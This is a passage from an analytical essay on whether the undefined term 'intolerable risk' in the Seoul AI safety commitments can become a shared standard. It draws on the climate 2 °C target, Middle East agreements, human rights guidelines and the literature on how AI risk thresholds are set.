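The Seoul commitments cover the first two steps, since the companies accepted a common phrase and promised to publish their interpretations of it. Nobody is assigned to compare those interpretations, although an outside organisation such as METR can do so. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds would have provided the common standard.

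### How "dangerous" became two degrees

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change contains the best-documented case of a vague term that later led to a numerical target. In Article 2, governments set the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they did not specify that level. In *The 2 °C Global Temperature Target*, Gao, Gao and Zhang (2017) trace the search for a figure through the texts below.

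| Date | Text | Position on a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | No "dangerous" interference, without a number |
| June 1996 | Conclusions of EU ministers | No more than 2 °C above pre-industrial levels |
| July 2009 | Declaration of the Major Economies Forum, with 17 members | 2 °C, the first consensus on it between the main developed and developing countries |
| December 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | 2 °C, in a text without unanimous support or legal effect |
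| December 2010 | Cancún Agreements | Below 2 °C, with a review to consider 1.5 °C |
| December 2015 | Paris Agreement | "Well below" 2 °C and efforts towards 1.5 °C, in a treaty |

The original vagueness was partly due to ignorance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its first report in 1990, and Gao and colleagues judge the science of the time too thin to support a specific goal. Still, people had already proposed numbers. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) traces the 2 °C figure to an aside by the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. In 1990, researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute suggested it as a limit, while warning that even 1 °C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage.

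Agreement took much longer. A decade after the convention came into force, IPPR, a British think tank, complained in *Setting a Long Term Climate Objective* that the convention's objective "remains undefined". *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* (Oppenheimer and Petsonk, 2005) reviewed the proposed definitions, and the examples of dangerous change implied limits from 1 to 4 °C. According to Carbon Brief, American diplomats reportedly removed 2 °C from a draft summit text as late as 2008.

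The convention's meetings and the IPCC helped to close the gap. The parties met every year from 1995, so they kept returning to the question. The IPCC wrote a special synthesis on Article 2 in the mid-1990s, and in 2001 it introduced five "reasons for concern", which gave governments a common scale relating kinds of harm to degrees of warming. It always declined to say where danger began, because it considered this a value judgement for governments to make. In October 2014 the subject was still so sensitive that a text box on Article 2 was dropped from an IPCC synthesis report during its final review.

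The third institution was a scheduled review. Small island states and the poorest countries believed they needed a limit of 1.5 °C to survive. When other governments settled on 2 °C, they agreed to examine the demand for the lower limit, according to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015). Between June 2013 and February 2015, more than 70 experts answered some 260 questions from governments. The organisers reported in UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) that the idea of a "guardrail", a limit that guarantees protection from danger, "no longer works", because serious harm was already happening. The Paris Agreement added the 1.5 °C figure in December 2015.

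This history only partly supports the optimistic view. The convention kept governments in one process and gave scientists a question to work on. But European governments chose the temperature limit in 1996 without giving a reason, rather than deriving it from a comparison of national reports. The IPCC's findings at the time did not support such a definite limit. European governments then promoted it in smaller forums outside the convention. Governments never defined "dangerous" but agreed on a temperature to use in its place.

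The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is weak evidence that demanding precision too soon keeps countries out of an agreement. It set exact, binding emissions targets for developed countries, and the United States never joined. The Senate had already passed a resolution against such a treaty by 95 votes to none, but Biniaz recalls that its main objection was the lack of mandatory targets for developing countries. On this account, the senators objected more to who had obligations than to how exact those obligations were.

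### How far the goal bound anyone

In Paris, negotiators combined binding procedures with non-binding targets. Each government must submit a national plan, explain it clearly, update it and accept a review, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. The review was important to negotiators who feared that a government would otherwise take its plan and, in the words of chief US negotiator Todd Stern, "slip it under the door, knock on the door, then run".

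The temperature goal applies to all the parties together, so no country can meet or miss it alone, and 2 °C does not imply any particular emissions cut for Brazil or Japan. Gao and colleagues point out that several emissions paths are compatible with the same temperature, and governments still disagree about how to share the effort.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5 °C was the parties' agreed primary goal, although they had written it into the Paris Agreement as an additional effort. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) explains that the Court relied on the scientific consensus and on later agreements among the parties. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court also held that national plans must together be capable of achieving the goal, and that each state must make its best efforts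 to carry out its own plan. The legal scholar Christina Voigt, quoted in DevelopmentAid (2026), praised the judges for interpreting the agreement despite "significant ambiguity in its text". The opinion does not itself bind governments, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes.

Biniaz says that the world was heading for warming of nearly 4 °C before the Paris Agreement and is in a much better position because of it. She helped to design the agreement, and its effect is hard to separate from that of cheaper clean energy. Her stronger argument is that a treaty with negotiated, binding targets would have attracted the EU but not the United States or China.

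Even so, flexibility did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. As Biniaz understands it, some officials in Donald Trump's first term wanted to stay and submit a weaker target, which the rules allowed. Trump left the agreement anyway, and did so again in his second term. In January 2026 his administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved by an essentially unanimous voice vote.

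### The Shanghai Communiqué

Wording can also be useful because nobody ever makes it precise. In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It did not challenge this position, and it reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement by the Chinese themselves. The rival governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent all of China, so the United States could describe their shared belief accurately without adopting it.

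The Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communiqué* (2013) credits this wording with opening relations while leaving room for continued American support for Taiwan. The foundation exists to honour Nixon, but later events broadly fit its account. Beijing went on claiming Taiwan, and the two governments established diplomatic relations in 1979 on similar wording. Both sides also had strong motives of their own. In ADST's oral history *Nixon Goes to China* (2013), the former diplomat Winston Lord recalls that Nixon and Kissinger had each decided to pursue an opening to China before they took office. But critics cited in the South China Morning Post's *Nixon's historic trip to China* trace the American dilemma over Taiwan to the same communiqué.

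Only the first of the four steps from phrase to standard took place here, when two rivals accepted the same wording and began to deal with each other. Neither had to report how it interpreted the wording, and a demand for precision would probably have destroyed the agreement. The agreement worked because both governments could put off the final status of Taiwan and still trade, exchange diplomats and cooperate against the Soviet Union. A company that has finished training a model cannot put off the meaning of "intolerable risk" in the same way, because its decision to release the model or hold it back gives the term a meaning.

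### The problem of hand-picked cases

Advocates of open wording tend to cite agreements that lasted. Looking only at these would make ambiguity seem helpful even if it usually failed, and it has failed in many peace and water agreements. Stix and Maas also chose their historical examples to illustrate a lesson.

Such lists also go out of date. YaleGlobal cited three agreements as examples of ambiguity that served the common good: the agreement on German reunification, the New START treaty on nuclear weapons and the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its participation in New START a year later. The Minsk agreement and New START no longer look like successes, though ambiguous wording may have had little to do with either of Russia's decisions.

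Like members of the climate convention, members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold regular review conferences. But the weapons convention has no formal process for inspection or verification, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member, and defectors revealed the program. Regular meetings and voluntary reports are therefore not enough when members can hide violations.

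A fairer test would include every case, whether or not it turned out well. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* comes closer to this. It covers all the pledges under the Paris Agreement and finds that ambiguous ones are less ambitious than precise ones. Uncertainty may make governments cautious, or governments that plan to do little may prefer vague language. The finding does not show whether vague pledges become more exact with time, but it is evidence against the idea that governments will promise more if they can leave the details open.

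### When the mechanism should work

The climate case and the cases that contrast with it suggest six conditions. The table compares each condition with what the AI texts provided when governments and companies adopted them.

| Condition | Climate talks | Bletchley and Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| An important party would refuse a precise text | The United States and China would not accept binding, negotiated targets | Unknown, since no government is known to have offered the companies a common threshold |
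| Members report on the same questions | National plans, with rules on clarity | Company frameworks, with much freedom over content |
| Independent experts assess the evidence on a shared scale | The IPCC, using global temperature | An international scientific report, but no agreed scale of risk |
| A named body must reopen the question by a fixed date | Annual conferences and the review of 2013–2015 | A summit in France, with no body responsible for proposals |
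| Influential members keep pressing for a stricter limit | The EU, then small island states | No such group is visible in the texts |
| There is time to settle the term before anyone must apply it | 18 years from the convention to Cancún | About nine months from Seoul to the deadline for frameworks |

The first condition determines whether vague wording achieved anything. If the same companies would have signed a text with a common threshold, the vagueness had drawbacks and no benefit. The other conditions affect whether a vague term is likely to become more exact, and climate negotiators had most of them in place well before they agreed on a number. For instance, IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance* records that the IPCC dates from 1988, four years before the convention.

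If the optimistic view is right about AI, companies' published definitions of intolerable risk should become more alike over time, and governments should draw on them when writing their own. There should also be a visible link to the summits, such as a law or framework whose drafters cite the Seoul terms. It would count against the view if the definitions stayed far apart, or if legislators had drafted precise rules before the companies met in Seoul.

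## The case that undefined terms postponed the dispute

Critics of open wording argue that it postpones a disagreement without reducing it. The later date is usually a worse time to settle the matter, because by then someone needs an answer, and one party may have used the delay to change the situation to suit its own reading. Optimists expect a term to become more exact over time, but critics think time mostly helps whoever can act without an agreed definition.

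### The Oslo process

The Oslo Accords set up a Palestinian authority with limited powers for an interim period, during which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization were to build trust before settling the conflict. The first agreement, signed in 1993, left out the main issues, which the Washington Institute, an American think tank, lists as the future of Jerusalem, the borders of a Palestinian state, limits on Israeli settlements and the right of return that Palestinian refugees claim. This was silence rather than ambiguity, but it had a similar effect, since each side expected the final settlement to match its own vision.

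In his Brookings op-ed on the 2014 talks, Khaled Elgindy argues that constructive ambiguity first prolonged the Oslo process and then doomed it. Throughout the 1990s the parties disagreed about what various provisions meant, so they delayed for long periods, renegotiated agreements they had already signed, and left provisions unimplemented. These disputes eroded the trust that the interim period was supposed to build. The hard issues also became harder to resolve as Israeli settlements kept expanding. By 2014, Elgindy thought the settlements and other "facts on the ground" had all but destroyed the chance of a viable two-state solution.

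Elgindy does not explain in detail why delay favoured Israel, but Israel controlled the land and could keep building settlements because the agreement did not limit them. The Palestinians had no comparable way to change the situation of Jerusalem or the refugees.

Water is a smaller example. The Palestinians wanted Israel to recognise their water rights, while Israel preferred to discuss how much water they would need, according to *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein). Israel recognised these rights in principle in the 1995 interim agreement, but the parties left defining them to the final talks. Israel used nearly 80% of the shared Mountain Aquifer. Leaving a right undefined keeps the existing division in place, which suits the party with the larger share.

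The American plan of 2014 was precise in some places and vague in others, in a pattern that favored Israel. According to Elgindy, it dealt in great detail with a long-term Israeli security presence in the Jordan Valley. On Jerusalem, where precision would have been awkward for Israel, American officials considered referring only to "Palestinian aspirations". But Elgindy also expected that a more detailed American proposal would almost certainly come at the Palestinians' expense. If so, the imbalance came from the difference in power between the parties, and clearer wording would not have removed it.

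The claim that ambiguity prolonged the Oslo process has better support than the claim that it doomed it. Almost seven years passed between the first agreement and the Camp David talks of July 2000, where leaders took up the issues it had left out. Three more rounds of formal talks followed, the last in 2013-14, and The Cairo Review's *The End of the Road* counts all of them as failures. But political violence and changes of government also damaged the process, and there is no way to test whether a clearer text in 1993 would have done better. In *The Fatal Flaw That Doomed the Oslo Accords*, the former Israeli legislator Einat Wilf blames constructive ambiguity for the collapse, while granting that there would have been no accords without it.

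Some writers defend leaving such issues open indefinitely. Middle East Quarterly's *Ambiguity, Coping and Governance* (2000) reviews a book by the Israeli political scientist Ira Sharkansky, who thought keeping Jerusalem out of any deal was the best of many bad options. Under his proposal, Israel would keep direct control of the city and Palestinians would take a greater part in its affairs. The reviewer was not convinced. Sharkansky's proposal also illustrates the critics' complaint, because leaving the question open continues the arrangement Israel wanted.

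### A water treaty in a drought

The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan combines exact figures with a few open terms. Its water annex, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Water for the Future* (1999), requires Israel to transfer 20 million cubic metres from the Jordan River to Jordan each summer, in return for the same amount of winter water from the Yarmouk, a tributary. Israel must also supply another 10 million cubic metres a year until a desalination plant is ready.

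Under the open clause, on "additional water", the two countries "shall cooperate in finding sources" for a further 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year for Jordan. The clause doesn't specify where the water would come from or who would pay for it. A joint committee had a year to draw up a plan, which the governments would then discuss.

The annex also has no rule for droughts. On the Yarmouk, Israel pumps a fixed amount and Jordan gets the rest, so Jordan bears most of a shortage. But Israel's transfers from the Jordan River are fixed with no exception for dry years, so on a literal reading Israel bears the shortage there. Fischhendler and colleagues report that Israeli negotiators had feared joint management would make Israel bear the shortage in droughts because it had more alternative sources of water. The committee the parties created has three members from each country,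 and the annex gives nobody a casting vote.

Israel and Jordan quarrelled over water allocation before any drought. JTA, a Jewish news agency, called the dispute bitter. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and King Hussein settled it by agreeing that Israel would help bring Jordan an extra 1.7 billion cubic feet (about 48 million cubic metres) of water a year, half at once and half after three years. The Independent reported that Israel met its obligations in 1998, the first full year of the plan.

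The following winter was unusually dry. Israel cut supplies to its own farms by a quarter, and in March 1999 it told Jordan that it could not deliver the full amount. By then it owed about 55 million cubic metres a year under the treaty and a 1997 agreement, and it wanted to halve that for 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water Shortage Creates Tension for Israel, Arabs*. MEES's *While Israel Reneges On Water Agreement With Jordan* (1999) reported that Israel wanted the two countries to share the deficit equally. Jordanian officials rejected this and cited the treaty, according to Kalman's *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty* (1999). For several weeks of the previous summer, residents of Amman had piped water on only two days a week, according to Global Issues' *Troubled Waters*.

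Each government had a defensible position because the negotiators had not provided for such a case. Jordan's parliament protested that the cut "violated a fundamental element of the treaty" but rejected a motion to cancel the treaty, according to JTA. The two sides had settled by 23 April, JTA (1999) reported, but they did not announce how much water Israel would supply.

The Israeli geographer Itay Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, used this agreement to study when ambiguity starts to do harm. He found that when politics and rainfall are both unstable, clarifying a clause becomes entangled with questions beyond how to divide the water, and suddenly gets much harder. There are early signs of trouble, but once a disagreement passes a certain point, it can quickly turn into a conflict.

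His companion study, *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008), is more favorable to the negotiators. It concludes that they included several ambiguities on purpose. Some let each government present the treaty differently at home to calm its opponents. Others left room to adjust the allocation in a crisis without renegotiating the treaty.

The 1999 dispute fits both studies. It escalated within days but ended in about six weeks, and the treaty survived. Later events also count against the idea that precise terms are enough. Under a separate 2021 deal, Israel supplied Jordan with a fixed extra 50 million cubic metres of water a year. That deal expired in late 2025 without renewal, amid tension over Gaza and the West Bank, and The National's *Israeli water supplies to Jordan drop by half amid tension over Gaza* (2026) reported that Israeli exports had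 halved. The remaining half was still supplied under the older, vaguer treaty.

### An experiment by accident

Oslo and the water treaty are single cases, and writers picked both because something had gone wrong. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, looked for a more systematic test. Governments usually save soft wording for the obligations they like least, so if they then neglect those obligations, the reason may be the wording or the dislike. A fair test needs an agreement in which some terms came out firm and others soft more or less by chance.

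Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991, guidelines for national human rights institutions, which are independent public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on legislation. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days, and few represented governments. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted a text behind the scenes. The full meeting adopted it on the last day without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in December 1993. The drafters knew little about the ombudsman offices common in Latin America, so the text tended to describe powers typical of those offices in soft language or omit them.

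Linos and Pegram coded 22 safeguards in the founding rules of institutions in 107 countries. Eight of the safeguards had firm wording in the Principles, meaning it was precise and had no options or conditions, and nine had soft wording. For example, an institution "shall" have a broad mandate but "may" hear complaints from individuals. The Principles omitted the other five safeguards, which some older institutions already had.

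The firm and soft safeguards seem to have been comparable at the start. Institutions that predated the meeting had 63% of the firm safeguards and 64% of the soft ones. Experts later rated the two groups as equally hard to put into practice, but rated the firm ones as slightly more important.

Linos and Pegram first looked only at institutions that governments founded after the meeting. These institutions had a 55% chance of adopting a safeguard if the Principles omitted it and a 74% chance if the wording was firm. Soft wording made no detectable difference compared with omission. The effect of firm wording was largest in authoritarian states, where it raised the chance from 42% to 81%. They then compared older institutions with newer ones.

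| Wording in the Principles | Democracies, before and after Paris | Authoritarian states, before and after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65%, then 76% | 65%, then 81% |
| Soft | 65%, then 64% | 64%, then 44% |
| Not mentioned | No change | A fall, but not statistically significant |

Linos and Pegram treat this second comparison as tentative because the two groups are made up of different countries. They suggest that authoritarian governments wanted to look compliant while conceding as little as possible, so they adopted what monitors could easily check and did less on the rest. The fall for softly worded safeguards is not statistically distinguishable from the fall for those the Principles omitted. The data therefore support the claim that soft wording protected safeguards no better than omitting them, but give less support to the stronger claim that soft wording itself did harm.

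Chile's debate over its institution shows how politicians could use soft wording. A bill gave the institution no power to hear individual complaints, and a government minister defended the bill by pointing out that the Principles did not make this power indispensable. A UN representative objected that it would be the only such body in Latin America without the power, but the institution opened without it.

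Linos and Pegram's study is a better guide to the optional parts of the Seoul commitments than to the word "intolerable". Most of the soft provisions in the Paris Principles are optional, with "may" in place of "shall". They resemble the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", or the examples of intolerable risk that companies "should" give. But companies firmly promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk and left only its level open. The study's findings suggest that companies would publish safety frameworks, which anyone can check, and do much less about examples and outside scrutiny.

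Linos and Pegram drew a similar lesson about the Paris climate agreement in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. They warned that states might concentrate on cutting emissions, where the terms are firm, and neglect adaptation to a warmer climate, which they are to plan "as appropriate".

### The reputational argument about company pledges

A company gains a reputation for responsibility on the day it signs a public pledge, and loses that reputation only if someone can later show that it broke the pledge. Signing benefits the company if the credit for it exceeds the expected damage from a proven breach. Undefined terms lower the expected damage by making a breach harder to prove, and they leave the credit unchanged as long as the public focuses on the signature and not on the terms.

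When a commitment's terms are undefined, companies that intend to keep it and companies that don't can both sign without much risk, so the signature doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A precise threshold would make signing riskier for the second group. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, suggests why governments might accept vague terms. States may create a weak institution to save face when there is strong social pressure to create one but lasting disagreement about whether it is worth having. A summit with a fixed date and invited press puts similar pressure on its hosts and guests.

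An early commentator on the Seoul commitments welcomed them as about the best pledge available short of every company adopting the same specific policy. The commentator checked which companies already complied with each paragraph, but pointed out that such a check doesn't capture where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient, which are the things that matter most in a safety framework. The commentator also complained that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks. Public discussion mostly divided companies into those with a safety plan and those without, and a company could probably publish a meaningless plan without anyone noticing. If that was accurate, a weak framework earned nearly as much credit as a strong one.

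An earlier set of pledges provides some evidence. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. The commitments included no criteria for this, so the researchers had to break them down into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. Some questions were still vague, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

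On public evidence through 2024, the companies averaged 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation. Companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and some may have kept good security practices private. So even after a detailed study, nobody could say which companies had broken their commitments. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. They want future commitments to specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.

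Delay may also change conditions in AI, as it did under Oslo. Companies keep releasing models while "intolerable" has no agreed meaning. A common threshold strict enough to rule out models already in use would require companies to withdraw products that customers depend on. Governments would find such a threshold harder to impose in 2026 than in 2024. The companies most able to influence a later definition would also lose the most from a strict one.

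### Two replies from the defenders

Defenders reply that the choice was between a vague text and no text, which is sometimes true. Fischhendler and colleagues credit the phrase "rightful allocation" with breaking a deadlock over water in 1994. It gave Jordan a word that sounded like "rights", while for Israel it meant only the amounts written in the treaty. The Forward's *The Limits of Clarity, and Benefits of Ambiguity* makes the same case about later peace talks, in which all sides stated their demands very clearly and made no progress.

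Linos and Pegram tested a version of this reply. They asked whether softer wording would have led a dozen countries to set up an active human rights institution, which they might have been expected to have but lacked. They thought it would not have in most cases, because of civil war, dictatorship or isolation. They found tentative evidence that three important countries, Pakistan, Iran and China, might have acted sooner. Firm wording may therefore keep some countries, including large ones, out of an agreement, though fewer than negotiators tend to fear.

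Nobody knows whether the companies at Seoul would have refused a common threshold. A vague text can be worse than none if it reassures legislators who would otherwise have acted.

The other reply is that a vague promise can still embarrass a company that misses it. Without proving a breach to a court's standard, critics can ask a signatory where its framework is, or why its thresholds would permit something that most people would find intolerable. The Soviet dissidents who monitored the Helsinki Final Act also worked with broad language. This reply exposes a weakness in the reputational argument, which assumes that only a proven breach can damage a company's reputation.

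The Seoul signatories also have to publish their own thresholds, so critics can hold a company to them, at least until it revises them. But criticism embarrasses a company only if people are paying attention, and according to the early commentator, hardly anyone was reading the frameworks.

### What the critics should expect to see

If undefined terms merely postponed the dispute, one would expect companies to have defined intolerable risk late, or to have published definitions with little content. One would expect any specific definitions to favour the company that wrote them, with thresholds above what its current and next models can do, tests that only its own staff can run, and exceptions for competitive pressure. There would be little open argument while models were far from any threshold. Once a model came close and a release was at stake, the company and its critics would disagree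 about what the same sentence requires, as Israel and Jordan did during a drought.

The strongest evidence against this view would be a company holding back a profitable model because of a threshold it had set well beforehand. General agreement between companies and outsiders on whether a model had crossed a threshold would also count against it.

Late and thin definitions are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies that did not know how to measure the risk would produce them too. The direction of the errors is more informative, since companies that were merely ignorant would be expected to sometimes set thresholds stricter than they liked and keep to them until better evidence arrived.

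## The case that nobody yet knew how to define intolerable risk

Optimists and critics both treat the undefined terms in the Seoul texts as a choice. A third view is that the drafters had little choice, because in May 2024 nobody knew how to state or measure a limit on the risk from an AI model. If that is right, diplomacy explains little of the vagueness.

The Seoul commitments give this view some support by referring to an evolving science. According to the copy in AGORA, the companies would take account of emerging best practice, international standards and research on assessing AI risk. But they give the evolving science as the reason their approaches may change. That wording would equally suit a company that did not know where to set a threshold and one that wanted to be free to move it.

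Better evidence comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which appeared a month after the summit. It looked at how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries limit risk, and found no good general guidance on how to define a risk limit. AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and regulators and scholars were only starting to discuss the subject.

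### Why experts found thresholds hard to set

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, held an expert session on thresholds with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several other organisations. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the difficulties they raised:

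- Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents.
- The systems are general-purpose, which makes it hard to estimate the risks they could pose.
- It is hard to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on what a model can do.

The OECD summary does not attribute these points to anyone, so a reader can't tell whether they came from independent experts or from companies that would have to meet the thresholds. The OECD had also run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, but the summary gives no results from either.

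Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but even those tests have limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that many people in the field regard model evaluation as an immature science. They quote the UK institute's own 2024 statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

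### What a full definition contains

A complete limit on risk has more parts than the word "intolerable" suggests. The table draws on Koessler and colleagues.

| Part | What someone has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Which harms count, and from which causes | US rocket-launch rules cover explosive debris, toxic release and blast. |
| Severity | How many deaths or how much damage | Many regulators have one limit for the death of an individual and another for an event that kills many people. |
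| Probability | The highest acceptable chance | In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. |
| Period | The time over which the chance applies | Aviation counts flight-hours, and the nuclear industry counts years of a plant's operation. |
| Territory | Where the harm has to occur | One US nuclear limit covers individuals within 1 mile of a plant, and another covers the population within 50 miles. |
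| Causation | Which harms count as the model's doing | A limit might include attacks by malicious users but exclude the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. |
| Baseline | What to compare the risk with | The comparison could be a world without AI or one with competitors' models. |
| Decision-maker | Who sets the limit | It could be the company, a regulator or an international body. |

A risk limit means little until someone says how many scenarios it covers. US regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three launch hazards, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the total. But a company that accepted a risk of 1 in a million from each of a hundred scenarios would be accepting about 1 in 10,000 overall.

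Of these eight parts, the Seoul commitments settle only the decision-maker, which is the company.

### Aviation's limit and capability thresholds

US aviation regulators say that failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. The rule specifies an outcome, a probability and a period, and leaves manufacturers to work out how to comply.

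A capability threshold states something else, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula that shows what is missing:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

One way to estimate the harm AI adds is to compare the expected harm from each route with and without AI. That expected harm depends on the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm per success. A capability test mostly helps estimate the chance of success. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm and can get access to the model, and the harm per success depends partly on society's defences. Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks if one company offers its model to everyone and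 the other only to a few vetted customers.

Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because model evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They wanted companies to set a limit on risk first, and then work out which capabilities would exceed it without further safeguards. They thought risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them, partly because a company could use the uncertainty to produce whatever low estimate it needed.

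They also noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. Critics of the companies expect thresholds to be too lenient instead.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 each year, and that a new model raises it to 3 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. Suppose also that a rival's model already on the market had raised the chance to 2.8 in 10,000, so the new model adds only 0.2 in 10,000.

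| Risk that counts against the new model | Limit of 2.5 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk: 3 in 10,000 | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Increase over a world without AI: 2 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Too high | Too high |
| Increase over the rival's model: 0.2 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Too high |

Everyone in this example knows the exact probabilities, yet the verdict still depends on the limit and the baseline. The limit of 2.5 in 10,000 is invented too, but the other two limits have real counterparts. A British safety regulator treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances.

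Koessler and colleagues report that other regulators are far stricter. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office treated even 1 in a billion as unacceptable for the same number of deaths, and accepted only 1 in 100 billion. Even in established industries, then, regulators' acceptable levels differ by a factor of 100,000, though some of the gap may be due to differences in what the limits cover.

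The choice of baseline matters more as companies release more models. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and ten releases in a row each add 0.9 in 10,000. If each company measures its added risk against the latest rival model, every company stays under a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they raise the yearly risk to 10 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues warned of a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

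Whether a model meets a risk limit can also depend on the period the limit covers. A yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 is about 3 in 1,000 over a decade, so a limit of "1 in 1,000" that names no period would allow the model if read as a yearly limit and rule it out if read as a ten-year limit.

Real estimates are also uncertain, which is the strongest support for the third view. If the true increase could be ten times smaller or larger than an estimate of 2 in 10,000, it lies between 0.2 and 20 in 10,000, and nobody can say whether the model meets a limit of 2.5 in 10,000. A usable definition must therefore also specify how to handle uncertainty, for example by stating whether the middle or the upper end of the range has to stay below the limit.

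### What better measurement would not settle

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply the missing definition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They reviewed the literature and existing company policies, and held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024. They published a first draft that month, discussed it at an online workshop on 16 December, and released the revised paper in February 2025.

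Their definition covers risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, along with inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". These risks may come from deliberate misuse, system failures or unintended chains of events. The definition describes the kinds of harm in much more detail than the Seoul text, but it does not specify how bad a harm must be to count as "severe" or whose view determines whether a change in values is "unwelcome".

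The November draft had counted only malicious uses of a model's capabilities as intolerable. The February version added harms that build up gradually, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Raman and colleagues justified the change partly with a forecast that the most probable harms would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical areas of life. They also cited their workshops and a new draft of the EU's code of practice for AI companies. But a harm can be likely without being intolerable, so they still had to decide that discrimination belonged in the same category as a biological weapon. That decision is part of the dispute over the breadth of "safety" that Matt Clifford predicted after Bletchley.

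Discrimination is a useful case because it is relatively easy to measure. A bank can calculate from its own records how often it approves loans for different groups. Raman and colleagues note that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. But no amount of research can settle whether a ratio of 0.6 should stop a company from releasing a model.

Their threshold for economic disruption depends even more directly on politics. They would call the disruption intolerable if AI displaced many jobs and, without measures such as a basic income, large groups of people were left with no means to live. The same model could then be tolerable in a country with generous welfare and intolerable in a neighbour without it.

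The two research groups also disagree about benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider how to weigh harms against benefits the central question in setting a limit, and they would allow a looser limit for a more beneficial technology. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify them, though they would weigh benefits at lower levels of risk. Both groups accept that AI risk is very hard to estimate, but better estimates would not resolve this disagreement because it is ethical.

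Proposals for AI treaties show something similar with a quantity that is relatively easy to measure. Many would regulate models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, this threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The gap may reflect different values and different beliefs about how dangerous a model of a given size is, but difficulty in counting operations cannot explain it.

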